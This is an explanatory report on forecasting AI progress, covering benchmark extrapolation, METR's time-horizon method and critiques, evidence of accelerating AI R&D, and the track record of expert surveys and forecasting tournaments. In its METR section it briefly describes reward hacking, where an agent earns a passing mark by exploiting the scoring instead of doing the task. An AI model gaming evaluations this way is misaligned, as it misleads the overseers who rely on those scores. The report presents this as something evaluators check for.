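The actual score was 94%, so the log-odds line from 2% came closest. The same kind of line from 24% gives a forecast 35 points lower, although the two starting scores are only weeks apart. The forecasts differ because starting at 2% includes o3's jump in the trend, which assumes that more such gains will come. A forecaster who starts at 24% treats the jump as a single event and projects the slower progress that followed it.

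With two points and no theory, nobody could have known at the end of 2025 which assumption was right. In 2026, log-odds rose faster than on either line, at a rate of 4.4 a year compared with 3.5 from the first starting point and 0.8 from the second. A careful forecaster would have used all the record scores in between and reported how much the forecast changed with the starting date. Small errors in the first score matter less. A starting score of 1% gives a forecast of 93%, and 3% gives 86%.

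Forecasters also can't assume that scores on one benchmark will rise as fast as scores on another. Over the same year, the log-odds of the best score rose by about 2.1 on both Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, and OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on a computer desktop. On SWE-Bench Verified they rose by only 1.2, perhaps partly because some of its questions are faulty.

Todd blames some of his own low forecasts on thinking in percentage points. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the two steps are 0.71 and 0.81.

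### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmarks saturate, but the length of a task has no upper limit. This is one attraction of METR's time horizon.

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the original ones took people between one second and 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the figure. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates from experts or from staff who tested the task.

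METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, which means getting a passing mark by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Next, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β · ln(h/t)

The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, and it equals h divided by 4^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a flatter curve, where β is 0.5, it is seven and a half minutes.

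The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

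METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the line's slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and signs of faster growth since 2024. METR soon suggested that the horizon might have doubled every four months in 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four.

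METR has also revised its measurements. It enlarged the set of tasks for version 1.1, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake in its results. In May it added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, and on the same day warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The Mythos result was already within the range that forecasters had expected for the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

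### Disputes over the time horizon

METR issued the warning because it had too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The top of the confidence interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. A forecaster can't tell from one such estimate whether the trend has changed.

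Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Advancing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

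In Epoch AI's copy of the data, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of under seven minutes, and OpenAI's o1, from December, has a horizon of 39 minutes. Leading models crossed most of the easy stretch that year, which could have made progress in 2024 look faster than it was.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data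 to test that.

Critics complain most about the kinds of task METR chose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly posted the graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its timings are closer to how long a new employee would take than to how long someone who knows the project would. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

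METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a better answer to the objection that the trend applies only to programming. It estimated horizons on other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. However, the data were often poorer than METR's own, and most of these benchmarks still had clear right answers.

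*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's defence is consistent with a large gap in level, since METR expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work. It is harder to reconcile with Naam's other finding, that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a short period, but if the difference in growth lasts, forecasts of practical usefulness will need to assume slower growth as well as a lower starting point.

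In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks address the complaint that tests are too narrow, but people have to mark them, and the markers may disagree.

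### Evidence that progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI used the index to examine 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. From these, it selected the 17 that set a new record on release, and compared fitting one straight line through their scores with fitting two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

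The acceleration is better established than its size or date. The two-line model beat the single line in 80% to 90% of the resampled data sets, depending on the criterion. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Fithian's easy stretch might explain part of that acceleration, but it can't explain the change in the index, which doesn't depend on human times.

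For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the later part. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

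All three measures that show acceleration rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up on tasks without a clear right answer. *General capability* adds that the index, like IQ, depends on modelling assumptions, so equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in ability.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after the break Epoch AI found, so this would be a further acceleration. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data.

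The public case rests largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3.

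METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

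### Why forecasters recognise a change of slope late

When progress speeds up, scores at first lie only slightly above the old trend line. In Epoch AI's data, the new slope exceeded the old one by about seven points a year, so after three months the gap was less than two points. The uncertainty range for a single model's score can be much wider than that (eight points for GPT-5.2), and new records came only about once every three months. A forecaster therefore needed roughly a year of results to distinguish the change from noise.

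Forecasters also cannot tell a single large jump from the start of a steeper trend until several more models have appeared. Todd recalls that in early 2025 people still did not know whether the faster trend from 2024 would continue or revert to the older one. Many of his forecasts assumed a rate between the two and were too low.

The same dispute followed METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. The company's unreleased models make that hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. In both accounts, progress sped up, but they give different forecasts for 2027.

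Even people with inside information were slow to see the change. METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025, and published its result 13 months after that date. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

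A statute might take four years, and lawmakers who rely on an old growth rate over that period can make very inaccurate forecasts. If the time horizon doubles every four months instead of every seven, it grows 4,096-fold in four years rather than 116-fold.

### Abilities without a usable trend

Extrapolation works only where a test already exists and models have begun to score on it. FrontierMath provided a trend for hard problems with known answers, but no comparable series existed for famous unsolved ones, so even a forecaster who predicted the FrontierMath score almost perfectly would have had no trend to extrapolate for them. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two kinds of problem. In September 2026, the month for which he gives the 94% score, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open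 problems.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Researchers can link an old test to a harder one by comparing the scores of models tested on both, as the Epoch index does, but they need to build the harder test before the old one saturates. Building harder tests is getting difficult even for the time horizon. In March 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, expected models to reach a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year and doubted that her colleagues could create enough new tasks to measure it. Projects that long may also not be single tasks, since people usually divide a month of software work into smaller pieces. If a group of AI agents could do the same, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for a project of almost any length.

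## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

People can estimate the probability of something no model has done yet, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics, whereas a trend line requires past scores. In a survey, researchers ask many specialists for their opinions, usually without rewarding accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events with a deadline, and the organisers later score the forecasts under a rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy. Many tournaments include *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

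Since 2021, most of these groups have underestimated how fast AI would improve. A few forecast it well, and the groups that underestimated AI progress sometimes overestimated other things.

### Contests on benchmark scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that the group had released and on which the best model then scored 6.9%. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The best scores were 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU.

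Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' ranges, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. In log-odds, the forecasters expected the MATH score to rise by 0.67, and it rose by 2.61, almost four times as much. They had forecast a little over 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but models reached that level three years early.

By bad luck, the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, which made the miss look worse. Had it come out a day later, the score on record would have been much lower. Hypermind's software also kept forecasters from entering very wide ranges. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which could enter any range. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

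The other two benchmarks tested image and video recognition. Scores rose somewhat faster than forecast on the video benchmark and somewhat more slowly than forecast on the image benchmark, which contains small pictures altered to fool the model.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, who answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given a probability of 9.3% to the scores that models reached on MATH, while the AI experts had given 21.4%. The probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

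Participants also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that this would happen by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across the four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%.

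The organisers also compared people with two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Across all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either formula. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. Most of the questions had nothing to do with language models, and many concerned rare events that did not happen or slowly changing quantities, which simple formulas predict well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, but it does suggest that an official who consults a single expert should also extend the trend and ask the expert to explain any difference.

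The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air that year and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

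### Two studies with smaller errors

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Prieto tested the Metaculus forecasts for bias by finding the percentile of the forecast at which each actual result fell. A result was at the 90th percentile if Metaculus had given a 90% chance to that result or a lower one. If the forecasts are unbiased, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the forecasts are too low, too many percentiles will be near 100. Prieto found no sign of bias over all 69 questions.

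Prieto also divided the questions by subject, however, and found that benchmark scores had risen faster than Metaculus forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly. These errors cancelled out in the total. The benchmark result is more useful to a lawmaker who wants to know what models will be able to do, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI ability. Several concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the count of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines.

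The forecasts were also not very informative. Metaculus did worse on these questions than on its average question of the same type, despite the prize money. About 30% of its forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

The AI Digest survey for 2025 was more accurate on benchmarks. Its 421 respondents forecast year-end scores on five of them. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 1 is the level of a human expert, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Forecasts were too high for the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for the desktop tasks of OSWorld (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). The only large benchmark error was on Cybench, the cybersecurity test, where respondents expected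 62% and the best model reached 82%.

The forecasters were less accurate about events outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration for a public survey. For revenue, 58% did.

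The AI Digest found most of these respondents through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than the rest, which suggests that the group's good results did not come from expecting fast progress. All of them were forecasting only a year ahead, on benchmarks whose recent scores they could extrapolate.

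### Forecasts about famous mathematics problems

Since 2016 a research project called AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. One of its main questions is when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart). The date moved only one year closer between the first two surveys, then 13 years closer in the fourteen months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so researchers seem to have revised their expectations only after the surprise.

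In 2026, AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

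This median is probably based on fewer than 1,580 answers, because AI Impacts puts most questions to only a random subset of respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted in 2023 responded. Its defence of the method is fairly convincing. The invitations did not mention AI risk, about 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey, and those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. AI Impacts still advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

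The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. The panel began with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In 2025 the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for that year, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

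In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Awan (2026) in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, according to djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

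Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that mathematicians are still arguing about credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute does not affect the LEAP forecast, which also covered substantial help from AI. It matters a little more for the survey, in which researchers estimated when AI would solve such a problem. Even so, the median researcher had expected this to take about 30 years, and it happened in 21 months.

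LEAP's panelists were already slowly moving towards forecasts of faster progress. They forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again in a survey that closed on 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average had risen by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The second survey closed just before the summer's events in mathematics. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* reports that it became clear around the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in the field.

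### Comparing the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of results. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but only slightly, and readers would have forecast well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

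Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July of that year. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

Todd's ranking is least certain for the company leaders. Unlike superforecasters, who give numbers, they make loose public statements without probabilities, so a reader has to interpret each one before scoring it. Todd also chose the questions and is a LEAP panelist. His own forecasts had mixed results. He gave a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 and expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a score that models had passed a year earlier.

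Within LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave very similar answers, which does not support the conclusion that people in the industry generally forecast better. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would have done so by chance. The panel's public members expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

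The table gathers the main results.

| Study | Who forecast, and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and domain experts, 2022 | Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% | Gold level in July 2025 |
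| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and domain experts, 2022 | Average probability of four AI outcomes | 9.7% and 24.6% | All four happened |
| Metaculus tournament | Users of the site, from 2019 | 69 questions on AI progress | Various | No overall bias, but too low on benchmarks |
| AI Digest survey | 421 members of the public, many working in AI, around the start of 2025 | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
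| AI Digest survey | The same | Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | The same | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Impacts survey | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Year AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2054 | September 2026 |
| LEAP | 339 experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

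### Why so many forecasts were too low

One explanation is that forecasters compared AI with slower fields. Superforecasters often begin by asking how often an event happened in a group of similar past cases, called a reference class. Someone who compares AI with technology in general will expect gradual change.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives this explanation some support. Superforecasters expected less change in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture than domain experts did. Their caution made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution may therefore be a habit that works well for most technologies but did not for AI.

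Forecasters could have used a closer reference class for MATH, namely progress on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who considered such cases would at least have given a much wider range. But the choice of reference class cannot explain all the errors, because the domain experts knew the history of AI and their forecasts were also too low.

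Forecasters may also have stayed too close to the current score. The MATH forecast fits this idea, since people who saw a score of 6.9% predicted 12.7%. In the revenue forecast, most of the error came from the growth rate rather than the outdated starting figure. The AI Digest gave respondents a combined revenue of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even if they had tripled the correct figure, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, which is $11.2 billion too low, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

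Respondents overreacted to o3's sudden gain on FrontierMath. Their median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced the gain, and about 10% above it afterwards. They took the new score into account but had trouble judging how much of the jump would carry over into later progress.

People may also assume that whatever is hard for humans is far away for AI. Mathematics is the best example. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the Olympiad medal the lowest probability of the four AI outcomes. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but the best score was 94% in September 2026. AI won Olympiad gold only ten months before the summer when it began solving famous open problems, although very few people who win a gold medal at school go on to solve one.

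Tasks that are easy for people can also be harder for models than forecasters expect. People easily recognise the slightly altered pictures in Steinhardt's image benchmark, but models improved on them more slowly than forecast. Whether software can check the answer may be a better guide than human difficulty. It fits mathematics well but leaves a good deal unexplained. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated scores on Cybench and overestimated them on SWE-Bench Verified, although software can check the answers on both.

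Respondents' written reasons partly explain the difference. Some whose Cybench forecasts were too low noted that the tasks looked hard but didn't extend the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suit programming and that companies compete to lead on that benchmark. Both arguments seem right, but the forecast was seven points too high.

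Todd says he forecast more accurately from the end of 2025, once he stopped expecting a partial return to the older, slower trend. Many of the low forecasts assumed growth that was too slow, though no single mistake explains all the results.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Wording matters little in questions about benchmark scores, because these questions specify a test and a date, but it matters much more in broad questions about what AI will be able to do.

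The largest known effect in the researchers' surveys comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Other respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. By comparison, a year of surprising progress had moved the first date by 13 years. A minister who hears only the first date will think the problem much more urgent than one who hears only the second.

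Some of the gap between the LEAP experts' 60% by 2040 and the researchers' median of 2054 for Millennium Prize problems need not reflect any disagreement. LEAP's question was worded to include substantial help from AI, which is easier to achieve than a solution by AI. LEAP's experts also answered in 2025, after seeing several more months of progress than the researchers had.

A median year can also hide a near-term risk. An expert whose median is about 2054 could still give a 10% chance of it happening by 2027, which is within the life of a law being drafted in 2025. Lawmakers who ask experts when something will happen should therefore also ask how likely it is to happen before their law is due for review.

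In a disputed LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute's report first stated that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

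Critics raised two objections in November 2025. First, the panelists had chosen the description that would match reality *best*, so a vote for the rapid scenario did not mean that everything in it would come true. The institute agreed to add this qualification. Second, the panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not the probability of each scenario.

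The share of votes a panelist predicts for a scenario can be quite different from the probability they assign to it. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of clearly rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. Otherwise, only 5% would choose it. The average share this panelist expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%, but the most likely share is 5%. The panelist could reasonably write down either number, and an official who read 5% as the chance of rapid progress would underestimate it by a factor of four.

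The institute asked this unusual question because nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid", but the organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward the panelists who predicted them well. The institute has since corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected much less had no suitable option. One of the report's authors replied that such a person could still choose the slow scenario as the "best matching" one. That is true, but the published figures then combine people who expect the slow scenario with people who expect almost no progress. The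 author also said that some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, so panelists disagreed about the present as well as the future.

### How much a few related questions can prove

An unlikely event does not prove that a forecast was bad. If LEAP's experts were perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance would still happen. To find a bias, researchers need many forecasts with reasonably independent errors.

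Errors in forecasting AI are not independent, because better reasoning helps a model on mathematics problems, examinations and long texts alike. This affects how experts compare with superforecasters on the four AI outcomes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of 1 in 500, a ratio of about 65. If the outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one, the Olympiad outcome, guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, a ratio of less than four.

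The truth is somewhere between these extremes. The experts' view of AI was still more accurate, but perhaps only modestly, and even the experts gave three of the four outcomes a probability of 25% or less.

A standard formula for correlated data gives a sense of how little extra questions can add. If every pair of errors has correlation r, then n questions carry about as much information about the average error as

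n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones and a hundred questions are worth only 1.98. However many questions the organisers add, the total never exceeds two. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but the consequence holds for any sizeable correlation. Twenty more benchmarks from the same year would teach researchers much less than a few questions from a different period, when other causes were at work.

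Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU, so some of the same progress surprised both groups. Treating the two studies as separate failures counts part of the evidence twice.

Older forecasts were less prone to underestimating progress. An analysis of 64 resolved AI questions from Metaculus, published in July 2021, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. A smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no detectable bias. Underestimates became common for the period from 2021 onwards. This looks more like a failure to foresee one long acceleration than a permanent tendency to underestimate AI. If so, a lawmaker who corrects for the error by shifting every expert date earlier could be badly wrong once progress slows.

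Anyone who counts forecasting errors in 2026 will also find many abilities that came decades early and hardly any long-range forecasts that were too optimistic, partly because the two kinds of error become visible at different times. A forecast that something will probably take until 2054 can be shown to be too late as soon as it happens, as this one was in 2026, but a forecast for 2040 can't be shown to be too early until 2040 has passed. Questions with a short deadline, such as the AI Digest's, avoid this problem because both kinds of error are known by the deadline.

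The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%.

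## Public predictions that failed, too low and too high

Lawmakers are more likely to have heard a prediction from a famous scientist or a company leader than from a forecasting tournament. Such predictions rarely come with a probability or a stated way to check them. Some have been far too low and others far too high.

Critics of language models often claim both that a model can't do a task and that it doesn't understand what the task involves. Anyone can test whether a model adds two numbers correctly, but no test score settles whether it knows what numbers are. A critic can therefore be wrong about the task and still reasonably doubt that the model understands it.

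### Tasks that models were supposed to fail

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form, meaning text without any link to the world, cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate two people's messages. It might pass for one of them in small talk, but it couldn't help the other use sticks to fight off a bear, because it has never encountered sticks or bears. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the prompt "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. They concluded that GPT-2 couldn't do the sum and argued that no pure language model could.

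The same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Its largest version got 80% of three-digit additions right, so the claim about arithmetic had failed within months. This result doesn't refute the argument about meaning, which Bender and Koller derived from a definition of meaning and not from test results. For the same reason, the argument is a poor guide to which tasks a model will be able to do.

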